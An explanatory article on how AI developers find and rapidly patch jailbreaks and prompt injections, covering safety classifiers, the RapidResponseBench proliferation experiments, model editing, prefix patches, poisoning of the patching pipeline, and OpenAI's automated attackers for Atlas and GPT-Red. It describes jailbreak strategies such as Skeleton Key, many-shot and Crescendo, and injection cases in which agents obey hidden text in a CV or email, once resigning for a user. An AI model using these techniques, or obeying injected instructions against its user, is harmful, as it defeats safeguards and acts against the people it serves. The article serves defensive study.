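# Rapid patching of AI model vulnerabilities before they are exploited

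## What counts as a vulnerability and a patch in an AI model

Rapid patching means looking for new ways round an AI model's safeguards and shipping a defence soon after finding one. Companies that run chatbots and AI agents work this way because nobody knows how to build a model that withstands every attack. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that full robustness is probably impossible for any AI model. Its stated aim is to find and fix the major weaknesses before anyone uses them for harm.

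These products run on large language models, systems that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests and often adds a safety classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that screens requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Here, a vulnerability is a repeatable way to get past these protections. A patch is any change that stops a known attack, even if it leaves the model itself unchanged.

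A jailbreak is a prompting technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Suppose a school's tutoring chatbot is instructed never to write pupils' homework. A pupil asks for a short play in which a character reads a finished history essay aloud, and the chatbot writes the essay as dialogue. This jailbreak is narrow if it works only for that essay. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks a wide range of prohibited behaviour, as this one would be if it also produced maths solutions, lab reports and translations.

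A "universal" jailbreak usually has a limited scope. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper on Anthropic's safety classifiers, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) call a technique universal if it consistently works on a majority of the target questions in one domain, in their case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that universal jailbreaks concern it because building such a weapon takes a long time and many steps, so a would-be attacker needs repeated help and gains little from a single answer.

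In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or web page, to make the agent act against its user's wishes. (An agent is a model that can take actions, such as clicking links or sending messages.) *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks an AI system to score CVs. One candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the system to approve it for interview, and the system does. The user is usually the victim, not the attacker as in a jailbreak, and this difference affects which repairs work.

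The meaning of "prompt injection" is not quite settled. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the term both for instructions typed by the user and for instructions placed in material the model reads, such as a CV. It calls the second kind "indirect". OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses "prompt injection" only for the second kind.

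### How this differs from patching software

SQL injection, the older attack in David C's title, exploits a flaw that programmers can properly fix. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A website asks for a name, an attacker types a fragment of a database command into the box, and a badly written site passes it to the database, which runs it. The repair is to send the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A programmer can find the faulty line, change it, and check the change. SQL injection is nearly thirty years old and, as David C notes, is now rare on websites, although it became rare only after a decade of breaches.

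A language model has no such line between instructions and data. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of tokens, and predicts what comes next. Developers can train it to give some parts of the stream more weight than others, but nothing inside the model enforces the separation. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. He is especially wary of filters that block known bad phrases, since attackers can reword them endlessly.

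An ordinary bug is a fault in the rule that handles an input, and correcting the rule can fix the bug for every input at once. A model's weakness is a region of inputs on which the model is too likely to misbehave. Nobody can list all the inputs in the region, and its boundaries are unknown. After a patch, the developer can test a sample of attacks and find that the model misbehaves less often on average, but this is weak evidence about inputs unlike those tested. Mathematical proofs about neural networks exist, and Vassilev and colleagues consider them promising, but researchers have not yet extended them to models of today's size.

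The contrast is only partial, because much of an AI product is ordinary code. If a fault lets requests bypass the classifier, engineers can fix it as they would any other outage.

This weakness is older than chatbots. In 2004 researchers showed that they could craft messages to get past the simple statistical spam filters then in use. In 2013 two groups independently found an efficient way to fool neural networks and other classifiers by altering an image so slightly that a person sees no difference but the network gives it the wrong label. These altered inputs became known as adversarial examples. Since then, according to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers have repeatedly published defences that they had tested against weak attacks and that stronger attacks then broke. Adversarial training, one of the more durable defences, trains a model on attacks against it so that it learns to resist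 them, but this tends to make the model less accurate.

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, cite a judgement that a decade of such work had made "limited progress". They instead propose rapid response, the current approach, which means watching for new attacks and adapting the defences soon after seeing a few examples.

### Attack success and false positives

The attack success rate, which recurs throughout the evidence on patching, is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. It depends on which attacks the testers tried and what they counted as success. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, score each answer against a checklist of relevant details and count it as harmful if it earns at least half the points that a model without safeguards would earn.

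Some such threshold is necessary because jailbreaks often make the model less capable. The same researchers tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions using two techniques that disguise both question and answer. Its score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one technique and 49% with the other. An attack that evades every safeguard but returns nonsense is hardly a vulnerability. However, the researchers point out that the gap between the two scores is worrying because it suggests that attackers could find other disguises that reduce performance less.

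A low success rate per attempt can also mislead, because attackers can try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.5%, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. This is only a rough guide because real attempts are not independent (attackers learn from failure, and some techniques never work).

A false positive is a harmless request that a safeguard blocks, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless requests it blocks. Even a service that blocks only 0.05% of requests will block 5,000 a day if it handles 10 million.

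Cunningham and colleagues measured the 0.05% figure in December 2025, when they ran their newest classifier system in the background on live Claude traffic. It is a refusal rate, the share of all queries the system flagged, so it includes any real attacks the system caught as well as false positives. If, hypothetically, 500 of the 5,000 flagged queries were real misuse, the other 4,500 would be false positives.

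Cunningham and colleagues compare their result with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues (2025) reported for the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*, a rate that would block 38,000 requests a day on the same traffic. This comparison probably overstates the new design's improvement. The older figure was an increase of about 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. When Cunningham and colleagues tested their own build of the previous generation on production traffic, it refused 0.073%, and one of their intermediate designs refused only 0.036%, less than the final system. Most of the improvement over 0.38% therefore seems to have come before the new techniques.

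### The repair cycle

Microsoft described an early version of the cycle in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024), and later versions work in much the same way. It used this "break-fix" cycle to make its Phi-3 family of language models safer. One team assembled examples of good and bad behaviour, trained the model on them together with ordinary training data, and ran benchmarks to pick promising candidates. A separate red team, meaning people who attack a system with the developer's agreement, then tried to break those candidates. Its findings shaped the next batch of training data, and the teams repeated the process several times.

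On prompts from the red team, the finished models gave harmful responses 75% less often, on average, than versions without the safety training. But the same team's findings had guided that training, so the figure mostly reflects attacks Microsoft already knew about. The team had also imitated only unskilled and moderately skilled attackers. When it tested a successor, Phi-3.5-MoE, later in 2024, a role-play strategy spread over several turns of conversation still produced harmful content in all four languages the team tried.

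Microsoft also measured how often models refused harmless prompts, and found that models which refused more harmful prompts tended to refuse more harmless ones too. The size of this tradeoff varied considerably between models. In one public test, Phi-3-medium refused 79% of the harmful prompts and 12.4% of the harmless ones, while Meta's Llama 3 refused 81.5% of the harmful prompts and only 2.4% of the harmless ones. Better training can therefore prevent some of the refusals of harmless prompts that a patch would otherwise cause.

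Microsoft ran its cycle before release, when no outsider was trying to exploit the vulnerabilities before they were patched. Anthropic and OpenAI describe cycles that continue while the product is in use and go roughly as follows.

1. **Discover.** Reports come from outside researchers, whom Anthropic pays through a bug bounty programme, and from contractors who watch public forums and black markets. Anthropic also runs monitors over past conversations. These can be more accurate than the live classifiers because they have no need to answer instantly, but for the same reason they notice an attack only after it has happened. OpenAI has built an automated attacker to search for weaknesses. In June 2026 Anthropic said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels round the clock.

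2. **Confirm.** Someone repeats the attack and checks what it really yields. Automatic scoring makes mistakes, and Microsoft's red team went over its scores by hand. It also helps to ask whether the attacker gains anything new. After Amazon researchers reported a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models and found that they could identify the same software flaws.

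3. **Rate.** The developer judges how severe the flaw is, and so how much of the remaining work to rush.

4. **Collect or generate similar examples.** A single report is thin training material, and a classifier that sees only one prompt may learn to recognise little more than its wording. Developers therefore look for related attempts in their records, or use proliferation, in which a language model writes many variants of the observed attack.

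5. **Fix.** The developer changes one or more parts of the system.

6. **Test for side effects.** The new version must stop attacks that played no part in making it, and must leave harmless requests alone.

7. **Deploy.** The change goes out to users, sometimes after a period in which it runs on live traffic without its verdicts taking effect.

8. **Watch for recurrence.** Monitoring continues, and a fresh variant starts the cycle again.

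Anthropic reported a trial of the middle stages in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). It split about 16,000 prompts from earlier red teaming into two halves by date, generated variants of the earlier half, trained a classifier on them, and tested it on the later half. Attack success fell from 11% to 0.53%. Splitting by date was sensible because a developer making a patch has only past attacks to learn from. But both halves came from the same red teaming, so the later attacks may well have resembled the earlier ones more closely than attacks from outsiders would.

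As a side effect, false positives rose from 17.9% to 21.5% on a set of difficult but harmless biology questions. Anthropic expected that more examples of harmless advanced biology in the training data would probably fix this, but did not report testing it. An average over all traffic can hide this kind of increase, because it falls almost entirely on the few people who ask about advanced biology.

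Anthropic needed 30 to 40 minutes to make the new classifier and one to two hours to evaluate it. Putting it into production could add days. These times start once the developer has examples, so they leave out how long the attack circulated before anyone noticed. For a well-hidden attack, that could easily be the longest part.

### Where a fix can go

The deepest kind of fix changes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained the agent in its Atlas web browser against attacks that had succeeded against it, then sent the new version to every user. The advantage is that resistance becomes part of how the model behaves everywhere. This is probably the slowest kind of fix, because training can disrupt anything else the model does and the developer has to check for that. OpenAI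 didn't say how long its fix took. Microsoft ran both quality and safety tests on every version of Phi-3 it trained. This kind of fix tends to miss inputs that the model can handle but its safety training didn't cover, such as requests in a less common language. It also doesn't reach copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

Safety classifiers are much quicker to change. Anthropic says it can often adjust its own within one to ten days. However, classifiers use computing power and produce false positives. The first version added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run the model, according to Sharma and colleagues. Cunningham and colleagues have since cut the overhead to about 3.5% of what their previous generation needed. Their system screens everything with a small detector that reads the model's internal signals, and passes only about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier.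 Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. Its patch for the technique in the Amazon report works in over 99% of cases, but also interrupts more routine coding work than before.

A classifier misses anything outside the subject it covers, and the first ones Anthropic deployed under its stricter safety standard covered only biological weapons. It also misses content it lacks the information to recognize. The previous generation checked the model's answers without the questions, so an answer in agreed code words could look harmless. Cunningham and colleagues built a classifier that processes the question and answer together, which at first increased the computation required by half. Anthropic allows weeks to months for redesigns of this sort.

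System instructions, the text a developer places ahead of every conversation, are easier to change because this requires no training. A developer could in principle change them within hours, but a new sentence affects every user and should be tested like any other patch. Typical changes warn the model about a trick or mark outside material so that the model can distinguish it from commands. These changes make attacks harder, but the warning is only more text to the model, and sufficiently persuasive hostile text can outweigh it.

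David C would put most of the effort into product configuration, which limits what the system can do regardless of what the model decides. He likes a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have no more privileges than a given party while it is processing that party's material. An agent reading a stranger's email would then have no access to sensitive tools. Atlas has milder limits. Fortune (2025) reported that Atlas offers a logged-out mode, where the agent works without the user's account credentials, and a Watch Mode, meant to keep users aware and in control while the agent is on sensitive sites. OpenAI also designed its agents to ask for confirmation before some consequential steps, such as a purchase.

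Fixes of this kind are the closest to ordinary software patches, since an engineer can check that a logged-out agent has no access to the inbox. They ship faster if the switch already exists than if someone has to build it. They make the product less useful, and confirmation requests protect only people who read them. They also do nothing about a jailbreak when the harm is in the text of the answer.

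The last option is to act against accounts. A provider can ban a user, limit the number of queries or require proof of identity. These measures don't change the model, so they can take effect as soon as the provider has identified the person. However, the provider has to keep records of what people do with the product, and will sometimes punish the wrong customer. The technique also still works for everyone else, including a banned user who returns with a new account or a stolen key. A ban is of little use against prompt injection, because the account used in the attack usually belongs to the victim.

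## Benchmark experiments on fixing an attack from a few examples

When a new jailbreak turns up, the developer may have only one or two examples of it. In November 2024 Peng and colleagues published the experiment behind the idea of rapid response, which tests how well a defender can block an attack from so few examples. They built a public benchmark, RapidResponseBench, which gives a defence a few successful attacks to adapt to and then tests it on new ones. They scored each defence on how often new attacks of the same kind succeeded, how often altered versions succeeded, and how many harmless queries the system refused afterwards.

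### Six attacks and their variants

The benchmark covers six jailbreak strategies, none of which needs access to the target model's internals. The researchers also made a variant of each strategy to imitate an attacker who modifies a technique after a fix. The variants were held-out attacks, meaning they were used only to test the patch.

| Strategy | How it works | Variant for testing |
|---|---|---|
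| PAIR | A second language model keeps rewriting the request until the target complies | Adds misspellings, stray characters and translated words |
| ReNeLLM | Hides the request inside another task, such as completing a table or a program | Hides it inside a different task |
| Skeleton Key | Asks the model to attach a warning to harmful material instead of refusing | Adds a further instruction that conflicts with refusing |
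| Many-shot jailbreaking | Fills the prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests | Uses more examples |
| Crescendo | Leads the conversation towards a forbidden subject over several turns | Also encodes the user's messages |
| Cipher | Writes the request in a code | Uses a different code |

Some of these variants differ much more from the original than others. Making a list of examples longer is a small change, but the same request written in two different codes may have no characters in common.

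Peng and colleagues randomly drew three sets of 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection. One set was used for the attacks the defence could learn from, one for testing the original strategies, and one for testing the variants. No request appeared in more than one set, so a defence could not do well by memorising the requests it had seen.

The three target models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, screened every request before it reached the model, so an attack had to get past both. The researchers screened only requests because this adds little delay and lets the user see the answer as the model writes it. Many-shot jailbreaking failed every time until the researchers altered it to evade the classifier, and it never worked on GPT-4o, so they left out that pairing. Another language model, Llama-3-70B,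 judged whether each attack had succeeded.

### How proliferation works

To proliferate an attack, the researchers gave Llama-3.1-70B one observed jailbreak and a different harmful request. They told the model to summarise the jailbreak's strategy and then write a new prompt applying it to the new request. They did this 1,000 times for each strategy, spreading the attempts evenly over many harmful requests. If the original attack took several conversational turns, the model also wrote several turns.

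The model saw only one example at a time because the researchers assumed that a real defender would not know which attacks belonged to the same family.

Many of the generated prompts were not real attacks. In one case, the model was asked to apply the Skeleton Key strategy to a request about bombs, but it wrote a prompt asking how to build a device that warns a community of an emergency. The question was harmless, but it went into the training data as an attack.

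Even so, proliferation made a large difference. Without it, the best defence still let through about 12% of attacks, averaged over the original strategies and the variants. With 1,000 proliferation attempts per strategy, the figure was about 1.3%. In the comparison without proliferation, the researchers repeated the observed jailbreaks until the training set was just as large, so the improvement came from the variety of the examples rather than the amount of training.

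Using a more capable model to write the variants helped less than generating more of them. The models tested ranged from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, and going from the weakest to the strongest lowered the attack success rate against the best defence by about 40%, though not steadily. A defender with a limited budget should probably pay for more variants before paying for a better model to write them.

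### Five ways to use the examples

All five defences used the observed attacks, the generated ones and harmless queries from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

The crudest defence used regular expressions, which are text-matching patterns, such as one that finds every word starting with "post". Claude 3.5 Sonnet had up to five attempts to write a pattern for each attack. The researchers kept a pattern if it matched the attack but none of a fixed set of harmless prompts. The system then blocked any request that matched any of the kept patterns.

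Classifier fine-tuning trains Llama Guard 2 further, here on 5,000 to 6,000 attacks and an equal number of harmless prompts. The researchers used LoRA, which trains a small addition to a model's weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. They then adjusted the blocking threshold so that the system refused as many requests on the training data as before. Otherwise, a classifier could appear to improve just by blocking more requests of every kind.

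The third defence used embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. The researchers trained a simple statistical model on these numbers to separate attacks from harmless queries. To limit false positives, they gave each harmless query five times the weight of an attack.

The remaining two defences involved no training. In the few-shot defence, the system looked up the five known attacks most similar to each incoming request and placed them in the classifier's prompt as examples. In the last defence, Claude wrote a short reminder to add to the end of the user's request, and revised it until it stopped a known attack without making the model refuse a harmless prompt. The system stored these reminders and chose among them by similarity.

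### Why fine-tuning did best

With one example of each strategy, fine-tuning cut the attack success rate by 99.6% (more than 240-fold) on the original strategies and by 93.6% (more than 15-fold) on the variants. Regular expressions also did well on the original strategies, with a cut of more than 15-fold, but both they and embeddings fell much further behind on the variants. The defensive prompt sometimes worked better on the variants than on the originals, which Peng and colleagues note but do not explain.

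Regular expressions are weak because they match characters, so a few misspellings can defeat one, and a pattern written for one code is useless against another. Llama Guard 2 could recognise many harmful requests before the experiment began, and a few thousand examples probably taught it to apply that ability to disguised requests too. The researchers point out that attack success fell sharply while refusals of harmless queries hardly rose, which suggests that the classifier had become better at telling attacks from harmless queries, though they did not examine its internals to check.

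The published averages suggest that roughly 2.2% or more of the variants still worked after the patch, if the two test sets count equally. The average success rate over both sets was about 1.3%, and a 240-fold cut leaves at most 1/240, or about 0.4%, of attacks using the original strategies, even if every one of them had succeeded before. That is a good result for a patch made from six real attacks, but the success rate for variants is still several times higher than for the original strategies.

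All five defences increased refusals on WildChat, by margins the researchers considered acceptable, and fine-tuning increased them least. The test was fairly easy, because the harmless queries used to make the defences also came from WildChat. The researchers concede that part of the good result may come from fitting a classifier to that collection. They had also filtered out anything that automated moderation tools flagged as inappropriate, which may well have removed harmless questions on sensitive subjects, such as a nurse's question about overdoses. Anthropic later saw false positives rise on sensitive but harmless questions about advanced biology.

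Fine-tuning a classifier may not be the best response to every attack. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) describes two later comparisons of attacks against defences. One covered 19 attacks and 9 defences, and the other covered 9 of each. No defence was best in every case in either comparison.

### From prepared variants to real attacks

The benchmark's largest weakness is that the same people wrote the variants and built the defences. Real attackers might vary an attack less than the benchmark does, or much more. They would also notice when an attack stopped working and try something else, whereas the benchmark's variants were fixed in advance. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who knew about the method might design new strategies to exploit its weaknesses.

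The experiments also assumed that someone would later detect every successful jailbreak. In practice, the defender may never learn of an attack, and then has no example to proliferate. The target models are also now more than two years old, and it isn't clear whether rapid patching would work better or worse with newer ones. Newer models can write better training examples, but they can also understand more elaborate disguises, which gives attackers more techniques.

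*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) replaced the prepared variants with real jailbreaks shared online, in the order they appeared. Its dataset has 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023. A classifier trained on the first month missed only 0.2% of attacks at first, but 5.5% nine months later. A patch can therefore become much less effective within a year even if nobody is targeting it.

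Weekly retraining reduced the share of missed attacks from 4% to 0.3%, with the false positive rate fixed at 0.1%. Each week the classifier labelled the new requests itself, and these were added to its training data as if the labels were correct. Retraining on human labels for every request did no better. The method worked because most new jailbreaks resembled earlier ones closely enough for the classifier to catch them, and training on those helped it catch the next week's. It fails on a completely new kind of attack, because the classifier labels the attack harmless and then trains on that wrong label.

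Piet and colleagues built a second detector for those cases, which is relevant to the assumption that someone will notice each successful attack. It separates the technique in a suspicious prompt from the harmful question, attaches the technique to other questions already known to be harmful, and checks whether a model answers them. If the model does, the technique is a working jailbreak, even if it looks unfamiliar. This detector missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%, while the retrained classifier missed 0.2% at the same rate. But it found some new attacks that the classifier had missed. The researchers suggest using it to alert human analysts, because it raises too many false alarms for the classifier to be retrained automatically on what it flags.

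These results probably still overstate performance in live conditions. The study covers only single-message jailbreaks written by people who did not know about the detector. Part of the timeline is also simulated. The researchers drew attacks from a website where users voted on jailbreaks, and picked the popular ones more often, so a popular prompt could keep turning up for weeks. If a developer had been blocking that prompt, its users would have had a reason to switch to another.

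*What Victims Take Away* (2026) comes closer to a live contest by studying a game in which players attack one another with prompt injection and can change their own defences. After a breach, further attacks from the same family succeeded against the victim 52% of the time before the victim changed its defence and 22% of the time afterwards. If the victim changed nothing, the rate was 55%. The same families succeeded against other players about 25% of the time throughout, so the change brought an unusually weak defender roughly into line with the others.

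This reduction is a little over twofold, much smaller than those on the benchmark. But players in a game are not professional defenders, and the before and after figures come largely from different breaches. Only 203 breaches allowed a direct comparison in which the same family attacked both the victim and other players before and after the change. Players who repair their defences may also be more careful in other ways.

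### Anthropic's adoption of the method

Anthropic adopted proliferation in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 safety standard. The standard requires the company to show that it can identify and fix jailbreaks promptly. Anthropic described the research on proliferation as an important part of its reason for believing it can do so.

Its own trial is the closest thing to a replication on attacks by human red teamers. Attack success fell from 11% to 0.53%, a reduction of about 20-fold. This is close to the reduction Peng and colleagues found on their variants, but much smaller than the one they found on the original strategies.

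However, the trial started from thousands of prompts, whereas Peng and colleagues started from one example per strategy. It is therefore good evidence that proliferation and retraining work against a large stock of past attacks, but much weaker evidence that they work on the first day of a new one. The trial was not independent either, since Alwin Peng and Mrinank Sharma, two of the researchers behind the original experiment, worked at Anthropic. Anthropic expects some future attacks to get round this kind of fix entirely and require a different kind of protection.

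### Editing the model itself

Improving a classifier leaves the model it protects as vulnerable as before. This is a problem for models that people download and run on their own computers, possibly without a classifier. Several research groups have therefore looked for ways to patch the model itself using few resources.

One of these is model editing, which calculates changes to selected weights, avoiding a full training run. A language model is a stack of layers, and part of each layer works somewhat like a lookup table. It takes an internal pattern *k*, the key, and multiplies it by a grid of weights *W* to produce a second pattern, the value *v* = *Wk*, which influences what the model writes next. *DELMAN* (Wang, Weng and colleagues, 2025) uses this structure to connect harmful words to refusals.

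They start by having GPT-4 pick out the harmful word in a request and write five sentences containing it. They average the keys that the word produces in these sentences, which gives a typical key *k*\*. Then they search for a value *v*\* that makes the model refuse the request, with a penalty for changing its answer to the innocent question of what the word means. Finally they adjust the weights so that *k*\* leads to *v*\*:

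new *W* = *W* + *R K*ᵀ(*C* + *K K*ᵀ)⁻¹

Here *K* holds the keys of the harmful words, *R* is the difference between the values they should produce and those they produce now, and *C* summarises the keys that ordinary Wikipedia text produces. In practice, the researchers spread the change over multiple layers to keep each adjustment small.

For a single harmful word with key *k*\*, the edit moves the output a fraction *s*/(1 + *s*) of the way to the refusal, where *s* = *k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*\* is large if the key is unlike those of ordinary text. If *s* is 9, the output moves 90% of the way, and if *s* is 0.25, only 20%. So the method disturbs ordinary language very little, but for the same reason it should be weakest where a harmful request uses the most ordinary words.

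Proliferation keeps the attack technique and varies the harmful subject, whereas editing targets the subject whatever the technique. Editing assumes that the model represents a word such as "hack" in much the same way however the attacker disguises the request. If so, one edit could stop many jailbreaks at once. The three attacks used in the text tests add an optimised string of characters, evolve a surrounding prompt, or rewrite the request (PAIR). None is built around a cipher, so the assumption remains largely untested on ciphers, where it seems most doubtful.

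Within those limits, the results are good. Wang and colleagues edited Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B using requests from one public collection. Attack success also fell on three collections they had not used, often to zero. In a case study, they made several edits in succession, and the later ones did not undo the earlier ones. This matters because a developer will have to keep adding patches for as long as the model is in use.

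*EVA* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), by part of the same team, extends the method to models that read images. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the edit cut the success rate of attacks that used specially altered images from 71% to zero on one collection of requests. VLGuard, an existing method based on ordinary fine-tuning, also reached zero there, so the advantage of editing on this model is mostly that it takes less work.

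In the *EVA* experiments, editing also reduced ordinary performance somewhat, although Wang and colleagues call the loss negligible. On MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of ten, four of the five language models lost between 0.34 and 0.58 points after the edit, while the fifth gained slightly. Most of the competing defences lowered scores more. All five models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the edits may not behave the same way in much larger models.

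### Small add-on patches

*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) describes a patch that adds a short prefix to every input and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The prefix consists of 50 artificial tokens, which are lists of numbers that don't correspond to actual words. For Llama-2-7B, it amounts to 0.003% of the model's parameters, so a vendor could send it to customers as easily as a small software update.

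Making the prefix requires a second model that already behaves safely. The researchers first train the prefix so that the flawed model imitates the safer model's answers. They then train it on pairs of answers, one from each model, so that the flawed model favours the safer answer. Either stage worked less well alone. Imitation kept the text fluent but improved safety only a little, while training on pairs improved safety but damaged the text.

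On a test of toxic language, the prefix reduced toxicity by 69%, compared with 73% for a LoRA patch with about 200 times as many parameters. The prefix slowed the model by 2.5%, against 24% for the LoRA patch. But Arif and colleagues found that the smallest possible LoRA patch also reduced toxicity by 69%, with only about 12 times as many parameters as the prefix. The prefix's speed is therefore probably a more important advantage than its small size. On harmful requests, the patched models came close to the safer models they had learned from.

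The patches were much harder to combine. On a set of difficult prompts, Llama-2-7B produced toxic text every time without a patch and 43% of the time with one. Averaging this patch with another that reduced gender bias returned the figure to 100%, and using the two side by side gave 83%. The best compromise, a single patch trained on toxicity and then on bias with some of the toxicity examples mixed back in, gave 58%. The researchers describe their patches as composable, but these figures suggest that a vendor could not issue a new patch each month and expect the old ones to keep working.

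The need for a safer model to copy is an even greater obstacle for rapid response. When a jailbreak is new, there may be no model that resists it, and someone would have to make one first. These patches are therefore better suited to distributing a known fix than to finding one. They also protect only the customers who install them, and someone who runs a downloaded model in order to misuse it can leave the patch off.

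It is hard to tell which of these methods reduces successful attacks most, because the researchers used different automatic judges to decide whether an attack had succeeded. Peng and colleagues used a Llama-3 judge, both model-editing papers used a HarmBench classifier, and Arif and colleagues used Llama Guard 3. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out that such judges define a successful jailbreak differently.

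### Protecting the training examples

Every method that learns from reported attacks depends on the quality of the reports. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that attackers who can feed examples into the rapid response process can corrupt the resulting classifier.

Defenders can screen each incoming example before a model writes variants of it. Huang and colleagues used a language model for this screening. It missed about 10% of the corrupted examples and wrongly rejected about 4% of the sound ones. Attempts to clean the rejected examples left nothing in 35% of cases and traces of the corruption in 56%. Discarding a suspicious example is probably wiser than trying to repair it, particularly if there are others like it.

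A developer can also generate the variants with a model trained to ignore instructions embedded in the text it processes. This completely prevented the corruption in the one case the researchers tested, but they used only fixed attacks and expect that an attacker who adapted to the defence would do better.

Developers also need to catch ordinary mistakes, such as the harmless question about an emergency warning device that proliferation treated as an attack. Arif and colleagues had a similar problem with their pairs of answers, and discarded any pair in which the preferred answer was still unsafe or only slightly safer than the other. A developer could also filter the prompts generated by proliferation, using a separate classifier to confirm that each one still asks for something harmful.

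It also helps to test the finished classifier on several kinds of harmless query. When Huang and colleagues ran the process with newer models and no corruption, the false positive rate ranged from 0.8% to 3.2% across four public collections. Automatic checks like these would probably add little to the days Anthropic sometimes needs to put a new classifier into production.

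## Automated attackers trained to find weaknesses before outsiders do

Proliferation needs a known attack to start from, and if a criminal finds that attack first, the developer is already late. Some developers therefore train a language model to attack their own products and build patches from what it finds. OpenAI has published the most detail about this, first for its browser agent Atlas and then for a much larger system called GPT-Red.

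### The Atlas attacker

In December 2025, OpenAI sent Atlas users a security update after its own automated attacker found a new class of prompt injections. Atlas opens pages, clicks and types in the user's own browser, so it can read hostile text in an email, calendar invitation or shared document and act on it through the user's accounts.

The attacker is itself a large language model. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. OpenAI chose this method because it works even when the only score comes at the end of a long task. The harms OpenAI had in mind, such as an unwanted bank transfer, take an agent many steps, and it is clear only at the end whether the injection worked.

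While reasoning about an attack, the attacker also tests drafts of an injection in a simulator. The simulator runs the browser agent as if it had come across the injection, and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the draft, and repeats the process several times before settling on a final version. The record is much more useful for this than simply learning that an attempt failed. OpenAI considers access to it an advantage over outsiders, who can't get it because the company doesn't show users the agent's full reasoning.

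In OpenAI's published example, the attacker plants an email in a user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks Atlas to write an out-of-office reply, Atlas comes across the email, treats the instructions as genuine, and resigns on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply. The user did nothing careless, and the request had nothing to do with the email.

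OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against the attacker, prioritizing attacks that currently succeed. Its staff also use records of successful attacks to find fixes outside the model, such as changes to monitoring or to the safety instructions that accompany each task. If outsiders are already using a technique, OpenAI can imitate it and put it through the same loop.

According to OpenAI, the attacker could steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, and it found strategies that had not appeared in human red teaming or outside reports. But the company didn't publish success rates from before or after the update, the number of attacks it found, or the computing power the search used. The account is good evidence that OpenAI completed the loop from discovering attacks to deploying a new model to users, but it offers hardly any evidence about how much safer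 Atlas became.

### Training the attacker and its targets together

There is far more data on GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5.5, then its best model, to attack. The training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of OpenAI's recent production models, which makes it the largest published safety training run.

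They built such a large system because ordinary adversarial training uses a limited stock of attacks. A model can learn to resist the patterns in that stock and stay weak against anyone who adapts. GPT-Red instead uses self-play, in which an attacking model and a group of defending models train at the same time. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and the attacker has to find new ones. A round of training works as follows.

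1. The system picks a defender and an ordinary task, such as answering a question by searching through files.
2. It picks a place where the attacker may write, such as one search result or the body of one email, and a goal, such as getting the defender to send a password to an outside address.
3. The attacker tests drafts on the defender, studies the responses and submits a final attack.
4. Automatic checks throw out attacks that break the rules, for example by changing text that a real outsider could not reach. These earn nothing.
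5. The defender carries on with its task, with the attack in place.
6. The attacker earns a reward if the defender does what the attack was meant to make it do. The defender earns a reward for resisting and also finishing the user's task.
7. Both models are then trained on the results.

The requirement to finish the task is important. Without it, a defender could score perfectly by ignoring every email it received.

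OpenAI made most of these exercises by taking tasks it already used to teach its models ordinary skills and letting the attacker edit a small part of them. With little extra work, this produced a wide range of situations, including web searches, calendars, coding projects and images. In one exercise, GPT-Red generated a realistic picture of a coffee shop receipt that included a hostile web address.

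Wallace and colleagues tested several parts of the design separately and found that, with the same number of queries, an attacker that refined its drafts one after another succeeded more often than one that made independent attempts. The gap widened as queries increased. In a smaller experiment, defenders trained through self-play were more robust than defenders trained against an attacker that never changed, even when that attacker could test and refine its drafts.

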